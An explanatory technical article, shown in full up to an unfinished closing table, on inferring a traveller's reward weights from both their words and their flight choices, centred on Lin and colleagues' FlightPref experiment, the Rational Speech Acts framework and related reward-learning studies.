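Like rescaling, potential shaping is harmless, but other ambiguities matter once the environment changes. Suppose a click on the website opens the booking page 90% of the time and an error page the other 10%. The traveller's behaviour reveals only the average reward for clicking. A reward of 1 for each page gives an average of 1, and so do rewards of 0 for the booking page and 10 for the error page. On a new site where the error page appears half the time, the first average is still 1, but the second is 5.

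Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, the data may leave the expected reward completely unconstrained. Their proof depends on rewards that vary with the state an action leads to, so it doesn't carry over directly to FlightPref, where the reward depends only on the flight's features and the same eight weights apply to every list.

### When varied options repair the loss

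Combining sources of evidence reduces the ambiguity when each source settles something the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any two sources where neither is at least as informative as the other. But they examined kinds of behaviour and comparisons between behaviours, and most of these sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

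*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) analysed this approach. An agent acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking a car, and the person also has a fixed reward function that applies to every task but is hidden from the agent. A car that parks neatly but blocks in the cars beside it earns a high known reward and a low hidden one. Because of IRL's degeneracy, a single task can never identify the hidden reward function.

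If the agent can choose the tasks, it can learn the hidden rewards quickly by binary search. A booking agent could do something similar with fares. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $300 extra to fly JetBlue, but the agent knows only that the figure is between $0 and $1,000. The agent offers JetBlue at $500 more, and the traveller refuses. The traveller then accepts at $250 more and refuses at $375 more, so the figure lies between $250 and $375. Ten such questions would narrow it to within a dollar.

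Amin and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to learn every hidden reward to within ε grows only with log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. Their construction needs so few demonstrations because it observes the person's decision in every state at once. A flight choice reveals only one comparison, so the number of questions would grow with the number of features.

A real booking agent can't choose which flights are for sale. For this case, Amin and colleagues let the tasks arrive in any order, even an adversarial one, and the person corrects the agent only when its choice is worse than the best by more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains every set of weights still consistent with the corrections, and it acts on the weights at the centre. Each correction rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the agent then fits the smallest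 ellipsoid around what remains. With eight weights, each correction shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least 5%.

The number of corrections is then at most on the order of d² · log(d/ε), where d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerance. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than about d · log(1/ε) in the worst case. For eight weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the upper bound in the proof is roughly 680 corrections. The agent would probably learn much faster from ordinary lists of flights, but this worst-case guarantee is of little use to someone who books six trips a year.

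An agent can also make few mistakes without knowing the weights. If JetBlue is always the expensive option, an agent that has seen one booking can keep repeating it without being corrected and never learn whether the traveller minds high fares.

Choices identify the weights only if the options vary in every direction of the feature space. Flight A has only the JetBlue feature and flight B has only the low-price feature, so a choice between them depends on the JetBlue weight minus the low-price weight. The choice between C and D depends on the sum of the two weights. However many times the traveller chooses between A and B, even with a known discount on one of them, those choices don't directly reveal the sum. A choice between two JetBlue flights at different prices depends only on the low-price weight, so combining it with choices between A and B identifies both weights.

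Options never differ along some directions in the space of reward weights, so choices can't reveal a change in those directions, and future choices don't depend on it. For example, if every flight belongs to exactly one airline, adding the same amount to every airline's weight raises every flight's score equally on any list.

As varied choices accumulate, they leave less uncertainty for the words to remove, so discarding the words loses less information. Lin and colleagues noticed that speakers often mention the same prominent features round after round, while each new choice carries information about all the features. But six rounds of choices in FlightPref supply at most 9.5 bits of information, which leaves at least 9 of the original 18.6 bits of uncertainty.

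Seeing more lists of flights doesn't help if the listener makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a traveller who doesn't care about price always asks for "JetBlue", and the listener picks the cheaper flight whenever there are two JetBlue flights. Each such list adds evidence that the traveller wants low fares, so the agent becomes more certain of this false conclusion. Amin and colleagues' guarantees don't cover this case, because in their setting the person demonstrates the best action directly.

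## How does joint inference use the words as well as the action?

Joint inference treats the traveller's sentence as a choice, just as inverse reinforcement learning treats the flight as one. The agent works out which weights θ would make someone likely to say "the JetBlue one" when "the expensive one" would have led to the same booking. This requires a model of how speakers choose their words. Lin and colleagues adapted theirs from the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) framework, the account from linguistics that Jeon and colleagues' formula for language matches.

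### The Rational Speech Acts framework

RSA formalizes the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming the speaker is trying to be helpful. Goodman and Frank illustrate this with three faces in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*. One wears a hat and glasses, one wears only glasses, and one wears neither. Alice says "my friend has glasses", and the only other thing she could have said is "my friend has a hat". People tend to conclude that her friend is the face with glasses and no hat, although the sentence is also true of the face with both.

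The framework gets this result from three simple agents, each built on the one before. The literal listener knows only what the words mean. It starts with a prior P(w) over the possible states of the world w (here, which face is the friend) and drops every state in which the utterance is false:

L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise

"Hat" leaves one face. "Glasses" leaves two, with probability 1/2 each.

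The speaker chooses words by how well they would work on the literal listener:

S(u | w) ∝ exp(β · [log L₀(w | u) − cost(u)])

Longer or harder-to-produce utterances have a higher cost. β works as it does in the choice model for flights. (RSA papers usually call it α, but α means something else in Lin and colleagues' model.) When β is 1 and every cost is zero, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the chance of saying u is proportional to L₀(w | u). If Alice's friend wears both items, "hat" scores 1 and "glasses" scores 1/2, so she says "hat" two-thirds of the time. If her friend wears only glasses, she has to say "glasses".

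The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker:

L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) · P(w)

At β = 1, a speaker who means the face with both items would say "glasses" a third of the time, and a speaker who means the face with only glasses would say it every time. With equal priors, a listener who hears "glasses" therefore gives the face with only glasses a probability of 3/4. At β = 3, the probability is 9/10. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, a 2022 survey, describes this step as reasoning about why the speaker chose an utterance rather than the alternatives. The prior also matters, as Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) note in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*. At β = 1, a listener who thought the face with both items more than three times as likely as the other would still favour it after hearing "glasses".

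Whether people listen like this is less certain than the early results suggested. In the first study of RSA, participants spread $100 of bets over three shapes to show which one they thought a speaker meant, and their bets correlated almost perfectly with RSA's predictions. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that such reasoning could pick out the intended object in only about 17% of that study's items. In their own three experiments, RSA did no better than a baseline listener that used only the literal meaning of the word and how likely people were to talk about each object.

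Their speakers did choose informative words, however, and reward learning depends mainly on the speakers. It doesn't matter much if human listeners rarely reason pragmatically, because the machine does that reasoning. Still, one-word descriptions of coloured shapes are very different from requests for flights.

### A speaker with two motives

In the game with the faces, the hidden state is the person Alice has in mind. In reward learning it is θ, and Lin and colleagues write the listener as

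p(θ | u, M) ∝ p_S(u | θ, M) · p(θ | M)

where M is the list of flights and p_S is the speaker. Their speaker has two possible reasons for saying something:

p_S(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

The first term, p_action, is the probability that a traveller with weights θ would say u to get the right flight from the current list. The second, p_reward, is the probability that the same traveller would say u to describe what they like. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the speaker's language comes from the first motive. Lin and colleagues call it "nearsightedness", because a speaker with a higher α cares more about the current booking and less about future ones.

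The formula follows from a small story about how a sentence comes about. The traveller first settles on a flight ξ, with probability p_opt(ξ | θ, M), which is the noisily rational choice model from the two-stage pipeline. The traveller then either refers to that flight or describes their tastes:

p(u | ξ, θ, M) = α · p_refer(u | ξ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

The agent doesn't observe the flight, so it adds up the probabilities over every flight the traveller could have meant:

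p_S(u | θ, M) = Σ p(u | ξ, θ, M) · p_opt(ξ | θ, M)

= α · Σ p_refer(u | ξ, M) · p_opt(ξ | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ) · Σ p_opt(ξ | θ, M)

The last sum is 1, because the traveller must choose some flight. The sum in the middle is p_action.

Lin and colleagues get p_refer by turning the pipeline's listener around. They set

p_refer(u | ξ, M) ∝ p_listener(ξ | u, M)

and rescale over the sentences that the traveller could have used. A sentence is a likely way to ask for a flight if it would have led the listener to that flight. This is the RSA speaker with β = 1 and no costs, except that a trained network stands in for the literal listener and its dictionary.

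The reward term does not depend on M because Lin and colleagues assume that people describe their preferences the same way whatever options they are shown. This simplification lets the model learn from a remark about long stopovers even when all the flights listed have short ones.

### Three pictures of where the words come from

Lin and colleagues compare their speaker with earlier ones by drawing graphical models, diagrams where an arrow from one quantity to another means the first directly influences the second.

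| Model | Arrows | What the agent can learn from a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference game | ξ → u | Which option the speaker means |
| Language-conditioned IRL | θ → ξ → u | θ, but only as far as the option reveals it |
| Joint model | θ → ξ → u and θ → u | θ, from the option and from the words |

The reference game has no θ. This does no harm in a game with faces or shapes, because a listener who understands what Alice means also picks the right one. With flights, a listener can pick the right one and still be wrong about the traveller's preferences. A traveller who only cares about getting flight A today could say "I never fly anything but JetBlue". That would get the right ticket, but if it isn't true, it would mislead an agent that has to book the next trip alone. Lin and colleagues likewise note that speakers who aim only at correct behaviour may achieve it by being untruthful about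 the reward.

The second row shows the speaker that a two-stage pipeline assumes, whose words give no information about θ beyond what the flight gives. The joint model adds an arrow from θ directly to the words, so the words can give information about θ that the flight doesn't.

Setting α = 1 removes the extra arrow and leaves only p_action, so the joint model becomes the action-only model. Setting α = 0 removes the flight, so the model treats every sentence as a description of the traveller's tastes and becomes the reward-only model. These are the two baselines in the flight-booking experiment, where Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 for the joint model.

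The joint model's posterior is a weighted average of the action-only posterior and the reward-only posterior. The action-only posterior's weight is proportional to α times the probability of the sentence as a request for a flight, and the reward-only posterior's weight is proportional to 1 − α times its probability as a description. Both probabilities are averaged over the agent's current beliefs about θ. If a sentence would be an odd way to ask for any flight on the list but a natural way to describe someone's tastes, the average leans towards the reward-only posterior even when α is 0.5.

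### Training and computation

The model needs the base listener, which the pipeline already has, and a base speaker for p_reward. The speaker works in much the same way as the listener but scores sentences against θ instead of flights. Lin and colleagues divide the scores by 3 before the softmax, which evens out the probabilities, so a single sentence moves the estimate of θ less. They train the speaker and the listener separately, with no shared parameters, and average the output of five copies of each.

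Training the speaker raises a problem that training the listener doesn't. The data are sentences that people typed while looking at a particular list with a particular θ, and nobody labelled which of them describe tastes. One player wrote "i like the flight that is $64", which no set of weights explains, so a network trained to predict that sentence from θ would mostly fit noise.

Lin and colleagues deal with this by adding a hidden variable that sorts the sentences during training. They assume that each one is either a description of the reward or a description of the flight, and they train a second speaker network alongside the first to predict sentences from the best flight ξ*. The probability of a training sentence is then

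q · p_reward(u | θ) + (1 − q) · p_flight(u | ξ*, M)

where q is the share of sentences that describe the reward, which the training also estimates. Suppose q is 0.5, and for some sentence the first network gives a probability of 0.02 and the second gives 0.06. The sentence then counts as a reward description with probability 1/4, and it pulls on the first network with a quarter of its full force. Over many rounds of training, "anything but american" should end up shaping the reward speaker far more than the $64 flight does.

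They discard the flight speaker after training because inverting the listener gave a better p_action. They also discard the learned share q that came with the speaker. q is unrelated to α, which they set by hand.

The reward speaker also has to learn that the airline's name matters. Training therefore uses up to four altered copies of a sentence, for instance with "delta" in place of "jetblue", and teaches the network to give the original a higher probability than the copies. Lin and colleagues say this let them train the speakers on a fairly small dataset.

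At test time, p_refer and p_reward must each sum to 1 over everything the traveller might have said, and nobody can list every English sentence. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) lists scalability among the main open problems for RSA, and this is one example. For both terms, Lin and colleagues instead use their fixed set of short training sentences, leaving out any that contain digits.

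The last step is the sum over reward functions, which the model approximates by importance sampling. The program draws many sets of weights at random and gives each one an importance proportional to p_S(u | θ, M), corrected for how likely that set was to be drawn. The average of the draws, weighted by importance, approximates the posterior mean, which the agent uses to score flights it hasn't seen.

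A more recent design replaces the trained speaker with a large language model. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents CLIPS, a system that infers what a person is trying to do from both their actions and their instructions. The language model scores how likely the person would be to say what they said, and a planning model scores the actions. CLIPS infers a goal for the current task, while θ in the flight game is meant to last from one booking to the next. CLIPS also observes the person's actions, whereas Lin and colleagues' agent must infer the intended flight from the sentence.

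### The two-flight example, finished

In the two-flight example, A is the expensive JetBlue flight and B is the cheap flight on another airline. The two weights are θJ (for JetBlue) and θC (for low price). The two-stage pipeline ended with the same means whether the traveller said "the JetBlue one" or "the expensive one".

For the joint model, suppose that the traveller can say four things. "The JetBlue one" and "the expensive one" fit A, and a traveller who wants A is equally likely to use either. "The cheap one" and "the one that isn't JetBlue" fit B in the same way. As descriptions of taste, the four sentences have these probabilities, up to a shared constant for each θ:

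- "the JetBlue one": exp(θJ)
- "the one that isn't JetBlue": exp(−θJ)
- "the cheap one": exp(θC)
- "the expensive one": exp(−θC)

Take a traveller with θJ = 1 and θC = 0, who wants A. The four scores are 2.72, 0.37, 1 and 1, so p_reward for "the JetBlue one" is 2.72/5.09, or 0.53. The chance of saying it as a request for A is 0.50. With α = 0.5, the average of the two is 0.52. The same calculation for all nine reward functions gives the posterior after "the JetBlue one":

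| θJ | θC | p_action | p_reward | Average | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.155 | 0.069 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.348 | 0.155 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 0.044 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.470 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.517 | 0.230 |
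| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.345 | 0.153 |

The averages add up to 2.25, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The mean is +0.49 for JetBlue and −0.22 for low price. For "the expensive one", the two weights swap, and the means are +0.22 for JetBlue and −0.49 for low price.

The next list has C, a cheap JetBlue flight, and D, an expensive flight on another airline. C scores θJ + θC and D scores zero. After hearing "the JetBlue one", the joint-inference agent estimates C's score at +0.27 and books C. After hearing "the expensive one", it estimates C's score at −0.27 and books D. The two-stage agent was indifferent in both cases.

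The two baselines show where the joint estimates come from.

| Model | After "the JetBlue one" (θJ, θC) | After "the expensive one" (θJ, θC) |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only (α = 1) | +0.44, −0.44 | +0.44, −0.44 |
| Reward-only (α = 0) | +0.54, 0 | 0, −0.54 |
| Joint (α = 0.5) | +0.49, −0.22 | +0.22, −0.49 |

In this example each sentence is equally probable overall as a request and as a description, so the joint means are exactly halfway between the other two rows. The reward-only model separates C from D by a wider margin than the joint model. But it infers no price preference from "the JetBlue one", so it could only choose at random between two JetBlue flights with different fares. The joint model also infers from the choice of A over B that this traveller may not care for low fares.

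The joint model supports that last inference only weakly, giving a probability of 0.43 to θC = −1 and 0.21 to θC = 1, where the action-only model gave 0.56 and 0.11. Lin and colleagues similarly describe the ideal reading of "I'd like the JetBlue flight" as showing that JetBlue is the more salient preference while leaving open whether the traveller likes expensive flights in general. An agent using the joint model's means to choose between two JetBlue flights would still book the more expensive one, though with less confidence than the pipeline.

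Silence about price is also evidence in the reward-only model. If both weights are 1, the traveller has two things worth mentioning, and the probability of "the JetBlue one" is 0.44. If θC is 0, meaning price doesn't matter, the probability is 0.53. Hearing only about JetBlue therefore raises the probability that price doesn't matter from 0.33 to 0.38. The effect is small here because there are only four sentences and the speaker is noisy.

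### What the mixture leaves out

The joint model distinguishes "the JetBlue one" from "the expensive one" only through p_reward. The action term compares alternatives, as Alice's listener does, but only over which flight the traveller means. Once the flight is fixed, p_refer doesn't depend on θ, so two phrases that pick out A equally well have equal p_action under any given set of weights. If the reward speaker had never learned to connect "expensive" with price, the joint model would lose most of its advantage on that word, and the action term could not make up for it.

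Lin and colleagues also tried adding pragmatic reasoning to p_reward, by modeling a speaker who thinks about what a listener would conclude about θ, but found no improvement.

The mixture also assumes that each sentence has a single motive. With α = 0.5, the traveller who likes JetBlue and doesn't care about price says "the JetBlue one" 52% of the time, between the 50% for a pure request and the 53% for a pure description. Because the mixture averages these two rates, it can't exceed both. But many people would want a phrase that both identifies the flight and describes their preference. "The JetBlue one" does both, while "the expensive one" only identifies the flight.

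Suppose the traveller only uses phrases that fit the wanted flight and favours those that describe their tastes, in proportion to the scores above. The traveller would then say "the JetBlue one" 73% of the time. An agent that inverted this speaker would get means of +0.72 for JetBlue and −0.17 for low price, and would estimate C at +0.54, twice the mixture's estimate. Sumers and colleagues use a speaker more like this one, with a single utility that adds the reward from the present choice to the expected reward from later ones.

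If some requests are only requests, the mixture is the safer assumption because it doesn't treat every word as evidence of a preference. Players in FlightPref made simple requests, general statements of preference, and many statements in between, such as "one stop that is short", which identifies a flight and also expresses a general preference.

Leaving the list of flights out of p_reward has a related odd effect. A traveller with θJ = 0 and θC = 1 wants the cheap flight B, yet the model gives this traveller about a 10% chance of saying "the JetBlue one" as a stray remark about tastes. Few people would ask for a cheap flight that way. In the table, the three sets of weights that favour B have a combined probability of 7%, whereas the pipeline ruled them out.

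In the example, p_reward is never zero, so the joint model can always recover from a misinterpreted sentence, whereas a pipeline that treats its listener's output as certain may not.

Setting α is harder, since Lin and colleagues use the same value for every player and every sentence. In their example, a user says "i like the cheap jetblue flight". The user may like JetBlue in general, or may want a flight that happens to be the only cheap JetBlue one on the list, and the sentence alone doesn't show which.

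## How much better did joint inference do in the flight-booking experiment?

In FlightPref, Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game, their joint model picked the traveller's true favourite from new lists of three flights 59.1% of the time. The reward-only model did so 57.8% of the time and the action-only model 52.8%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

### The game

Lin and colleagues recruited U.S. workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them at random. One played a customer who needed flights to business meetings, and the other played a new personal assistant. The game drew the customer's eight weights at random and hid them from the assistant. Four weights were for airlines (American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest), and the others were for price, number of stops, length of the longest stop, and how long before the meeting the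 flight arrived.

Each game had six rounds. The list of three flights changed every round, but the customer's weights stayed the same. In the first round, the customer described their favourite flight, the best one under their weights. In each later round, the assistant could guess the customer's favourite or ask for another description. After a wrong guess, the customer had to describe the right flight.

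The pair gained 25 points for a correct choice, lost 100 for a wrong one, and lost 20 for asking for help. Workers earned $4 for half an hour's work, plus 20 cents for every 25 points. If a request for help settled the round at −20 points, guessing beat asking for help on average only when the assistant was more than 64% sure. If a customer said just enough to identify the current flight, the assistant would have to ask for help in every round, so the scoring rewarded customers for explaining their tastes. The instructions also encouraged this by asking workers to imagine a customer who hopes that the assistant will eventually book the right flights unaided.

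The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games, or about three per game, since customers wrote nothing in rounds where the assistant guessed correctly without help. Lin and colleagues evaluated their models on the 91 highest-scoring games and used the rest for development.

### Scoring the models

In the evaluation, each model took the assistant's place. After each utterance in a game, it updated its estimate of the weights using the utterance and the list of flights. Lin and colleagues then generated 1,000 random lists of three flights and measured how often the same flight was best under both the estimated and the true weights. Held-out accuracy is the average of these rates over all rounds.

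This is harder than booking the flight the customer just described, because the model gets no description of the new lists. The measure is also strict. Choosing a flight almost as good as the best one counts as a miss, just like choosing the worst, so accuracy doesn't show how much a customer would lose by letting the agent book alone.

Lin and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the estimated and true weights, which doesn't depend on which flights are listed. This distance includes errors that never affect a booking. For example, if the true weights are (1, −0.5) and the estimate is (0.5, −0.25), the distance is 0.56, but both sets of weights rank every flight identically.

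For comparison, they scored agents that knew one, two, three or four randomly chosen weights exactly and nothing about the rest.

| Agent | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3 |
| Knows one weight | 43.0 |
| Knows two weights | 51.5 |
| Action-only model | 52.8 |
| Reward-only model | 57.8 |
| Joint model | 59.1 |
| Knows three weights | 60.2 |
| Knows four weights | 64.7 |

The joint model did almost as well as an agent that knew three weights exactly, though it probably had partial information about many weights instead. The task is hard, and even an agent that knows half the weights exactly picks the wrong flight more than a third of the time.

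Lin and colleagues report that the joint model improved on the action-only model by 12% in relative terms, which is 6.3 points divided by 52.8. The improvement is about a third when measured from chance, because the action-only model scored 19.5 points above random guessing and the joint model 25.8. A customer would get roughly six more correct bookings in every hundred.

The joint model's lead over each of the other models was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test data many times and compares two models on each resample. Its lead over the reward-only model was only 1.3 points, and each model's accuracy has a standard error of about one point. The paired test can detect such a small difference because the models faced the same rounds, so the effect of rounds that are hard for all of them cancels out. However, rounds from one game share a customer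 and a set of weights, so the 91 games provide less independent evidence than the number of rounds suggests.

### Words against actions

The reward-only model ignores the flights on offer, yet it beat the action-only model by 5.0 points. Most of joint inference's 6.3-point gain therefore comes from treating the words as a description of the customer's tastes. Evidence from the selected flight added the other 1.3 points.

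The flight was still informative. The action-only model, which used only the flight, scored 19.5 points above chance, and the reward-only model, which used only the words, scored 24.5 above. Using both gave 25.8, far less than the sum. Part of the shortfall arises because accuracy rises more slowly as an agent learns more. The rest comes from overlap, because a customer who asks for the cheapest flight also wants a cheap flight, and both facts are evidence about the same weight.

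Lin and colleagues show one round with this kind of overlap and one without. In the first, the customer's words suggested that they liked flights arriving long before the meeting, and the flight they wanted arrived earlier than the other two. Both single-source models moved towards a positive weight on arrival time, so the joint model put more probability on a positive weight. In the second, the customer talked about price and stops, and their choice of flight was evidence about arrival time, which they hadn't mentioned, so the joint model learned about all three features.

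Results for single utterances varied much more than the averages. After "the cheaper the better", the action-only model was 37 points more accurate than the reward-only model. After a long message from a customer who refused to fly Delta or American and explained what they liked about stopovers, the action-only model was 52 points less accurate. Lin and colleagues conclude that the words help most when they describe the reward in detail, and the action helps most when the utterance is less informative. But "the cheaper the better" is a general statement of taste, which is what the reward-only model was built for. That model was probably less accurate there because the sentence covers one feature, while the choice of flight is evidence about all eight.

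Much of the reward-only model's accuracy also comes from its model of the speaker. Lin and colleagues built two variants without a speaker model, which go directly from a sentence to probabilities over the weights. The first used the network they had already trained but normalized its scores over reward functions instead of sentences, and it scored 53.6%. The second used a network trained from the start to predict the weights, and it scored 52.7%. Both did about as well as the action-only model, so using the words directly gives little advantage unless the model also accounts for what else the customer could have said.

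They compare these figures with the joint model's 59.1% and report a benefit of 5 to 6 points. But the variants use only the words, so the fairer comparison is with the reward-only model's 57.8%, which reduces the benefit to 4 to 5 points.

The variant that reuses the trained network differs from the reward-only model in one step. Both score every pairing of a sentence with a set of weights, but only the reward-only model then divides by the total score of all the sentences that a speaker with those weights might have used. In the two-flight example, that division let the model infer something from the traveller not mentioning price. Without it, "the JetBlue one" scores 2.72 whether a traveller who likes JetBlue also likes low prices or doesn't care about them, so the model can't tell the two apart.

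### How the gap changes with more utterances

The joint model beat the action-only model at every number of utterances, but its lead generally shrank as utterances accumulated. Its lead over the reward-only model generally grew, and became statistically significant only after five or more utterances.

This fits speakers' habit of naming the same prominent features round after round. A customer's words matter most to the agent when the customer is new, and their choices matter more as the agent gets to know them.

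The evidence for the later part of this pattern is weak. Fewer than 25 samples had five utterances and fewer than 25 had six, so Lin and colleagues combined the two groups. A customer wrote a fifth or sixth description only if the assistant had kept asking or guessing wrong, so the right-hand end of the curve covers the games that went least smoothly. Some of the change along the curve may come from this different mix of games rather than from learning.

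The same imbalance affects the overall figures. Few games reach a sixth utterance, so an average over all rounds mostly reflects the early ones, where the action-only model is furthest behind. An agent that had served the same customer for years would probably gain less than 6.3 points from considering the words, though six rounds are too few to estimate how much less.

### What limited the joint model

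Lin and colleagues tested a hypothetical agent that could switch between the action-only and reward-only models in each round and always used whichever was more accurate on the new lists. It scored 62.9%, 5.1 points above the reward-only model. The joint model scored only 1.3 points above the reward-only model.

No real agent could switch like this, because choosing the better model requires knowing the true weights. But the result shows that a fixed mixture wastes evidence. The joint model gave the same prior weight to both motives in every sentence, even though some messages are plainly requests and others are plainly descriptions. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the balance according to the utterance or what the agent knows about the user. A better way of combining the two sources of evidence could exceed 62.9%, because the switching agent ignores one of them in every round.

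The listener's 74% accuracy also limited the joint model's lead. Skipping the rounds where the listener picked the wrong flight added 4 points to that lead over the reward-only model after six utterances, so the action evidence helped more than the 1.3-point average suggests. This estimate has the same weakness as the other six-utterance results, and skipping those rounds also removes sentences that may have been hard to interpret in any way.

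Listener errors hurt the action-only model most because it has no other source of evidence. If customers clicked on the flight they wanted, the action-only model would improve too, but it isn't known how much of the 6.3-point gap would remain.

### How far the comparison reaches

Lin and colleagues claim in their abstract to get better results than "past work that first maps language to actions", but they didn't run the earlier systems. Their baseline is the joint model without its reward term, and it keeps the listener's full distribution over flights. A pipeline that passes on a single flight would probably do worse, which would make the gap larger than 6.3 points. Against the earlier systems on their own tasks, the gap might be close to zero, because commands such as "go to the red door" convey little beyond the action.

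Several features of the game probably helped the models that use the words. The customers could see their weights, and the points and instructions encouraged them to describe preferences that a real traveller might never have put into words. Selecting high-scoring games for the test probably helped these models further, because pairs scored highest when the assistant needed little help, which usually means that the first descriptions were good. High scores could also come from easy weights or lucky guesses, so the selection isn't purely one of good communicators. Someone booking on an ordinary website has less reason to explain their preferences, which would leave the reward-only model with less information.

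Random weights also simplified the problem for every model, because each possible set of weights was equally likely and the models correctly assumed this from the start. Real travellers mostly prefer cheaper flights, so an agent could guess many of their preferences before hearing anything, and either source of evidence would add less. Lin and colleagues propose studying people's real preferences next.

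Both the true reward functions and the ones the models could infer were linear, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone wants a JetBlue flight only if it is nonstop. A choice among three flights also carries far less information than a robot's path through a room or a choice among hundreds of flights could. Lin and colleagues expect actions to contribute more in such tasks because actions show fine trade-offs that are hard to put into words. If so, the split of 5.0 and 1.3 points is specific to this game.

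The experiment dates from 2022, and its listener and speaker both used BERT-base, a network with about 110 million parameters. Current language models are thousands of times larger. A better network would identify flights more reliably, which would strengthen the evidence from actions, and understand long descriptions better, which would strengthen the evidence from words. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

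### Later work with the game

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between the action-only, reward-only and joint models on FlightPref, though three have used the data or a simplified version of the game for other purposes.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, took 20 reward functions with the customers' own descriptions and had GPT-4 mark which of the eight features each description mentioned. Their method assumes that the unmentioned features didn't matter to the choice and uses this assumption to create extra training data. For example, a customer might prefer a $400 JetBlue flight with one stop to a $300 Delta flight with two, and mention only the airline. The method then swaps the prices and the stops and adds a comparison in which the customer prefers a $300 JetBlue flight with two stops to a $400 Delta flight with one.

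The resulting reward models became accurate with fewer comparisons than models trained only on which flight the customer preferred. This agrees with the FlightPref result that people's words give information that their choices don't. The experiment is a weaker test of the words themselves, because the better method also used separate answers about each feature, such as which flight had the better price. Peng and colleagues also ignored the order of the rounds, so their results can't confirm the trend over utterances.

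Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a version without the customer's descriptions. It has four features, 624 simulated users and five rounds, and the assistant learns which flight the user chose after each round. An exact Bayesian learner picked the best flight from new lists 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the language models they tested hardly improved after the first round. The Bayesian learner is in effect an action-only model with a perfect listener, so its 81% shows how accurate predictions from choices alone can be when there are few features and no listener errors. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 52.8% in FlightPref, where there were twice as many features and the models had to work out each choice from a sentence.

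*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) used the same choice-only version to study how language models represent a user's preferences internally. It examined two models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. The one trained to imitate the exact Bayesian learner's recommendations agreed with that learner 84% of the time, and the one trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time. Neither model received a description from the user, so the results don't measure how much the user's words help.

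Qiu and colleagues also tested people's real preferences, which FlightPref didn't. They asked 500 people to rate how much they cared about each feature and then choose a flight from each of five lists. Every system that learned from choices, including the exact Bayesian learner, was much less accurate for these people than for the simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. Off-the-shelf language models did well from the start without learning anything about the individual, probably because many people want similar things, such as low fares. The joint model in FlightPref assumes, like the Bayesian learner, that people always want the best flight under their weights. That was reasonable for workers who earned a bonus for following assigned weights, but it would lead to more errors with travellers choosing for themselves.

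## What if the listener is wrong about why the speaker chose those words?

An agent that learns from a traveller's wording has to assume something about why the traveller chose it. FlightPref rewarded customers for explaining what they liked, so it made sense to read their sentences partly as descriptions of taste. But a traveller in a hurry may say "the JetBlue one" only because that is the quickest way to identify a flight. An agent that treats this as a lasting preference for JetBlue will get later bookings wrong.

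### Do people put preferences into their words?

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied what people say when they can give advice in any form. They recruited 208 people on Mechanical Turk and paired them as teachers and learners. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, but only the teacher could see the values. An object's colour determined whether it gained or lost points, and its shape determined how many. After each of the ten rounds, the teacher could send the learner as many chat messages as they liked.

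Teachers volunteered descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", in 34% of rounds. They praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of rounds, and told the learner what it should have done in 6%. They tended to describe the values early on and switch to praise as the learner improved. Commands were probably rare because listing the best set of objects takes longer than saying which colour is good. For a traveller, though, naming a flight is easier than describing a set of trade-offs. The game shows that people describe preferences when they are teaching, but the 34% can't be applied to booking requests.

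To learn from all these messages, the method splits each one into a sentiment ζ, a number for how positive it is, and a list f of the features it is about. It assumes that

ζ = f·θ + noise

and uses Bayesian linear regression to find weights θ that explain the sentiments. For "good job", f counts the features of the objects the robot has just collected. For "top left would have been better", it counts the features of the objects in that corner. For a message about light-blue squares, it marks blue squares and nothing else. Praise therefore spreads credit over everything the robot picked up, as inverse reinforcement learning does, while a description credits only the feature it names.

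Sumers and colleagues built three learners. The literal one works as above. The pragmatic one adds two rules about how people talk. It treats mentioning a feature without giving an opinion ("pink circles") as approval, and it lowers the value of any feature the message leaves out, on the assumption that the teacher would have mentioned anything useful. The third is a small neural network, trained on 388 rounds between human pairs, that predicts the weights from the message and the robot's behaviour. Another 148 people then each taught one of the three learners live.

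| Learner | Average score (% of the best possible) |
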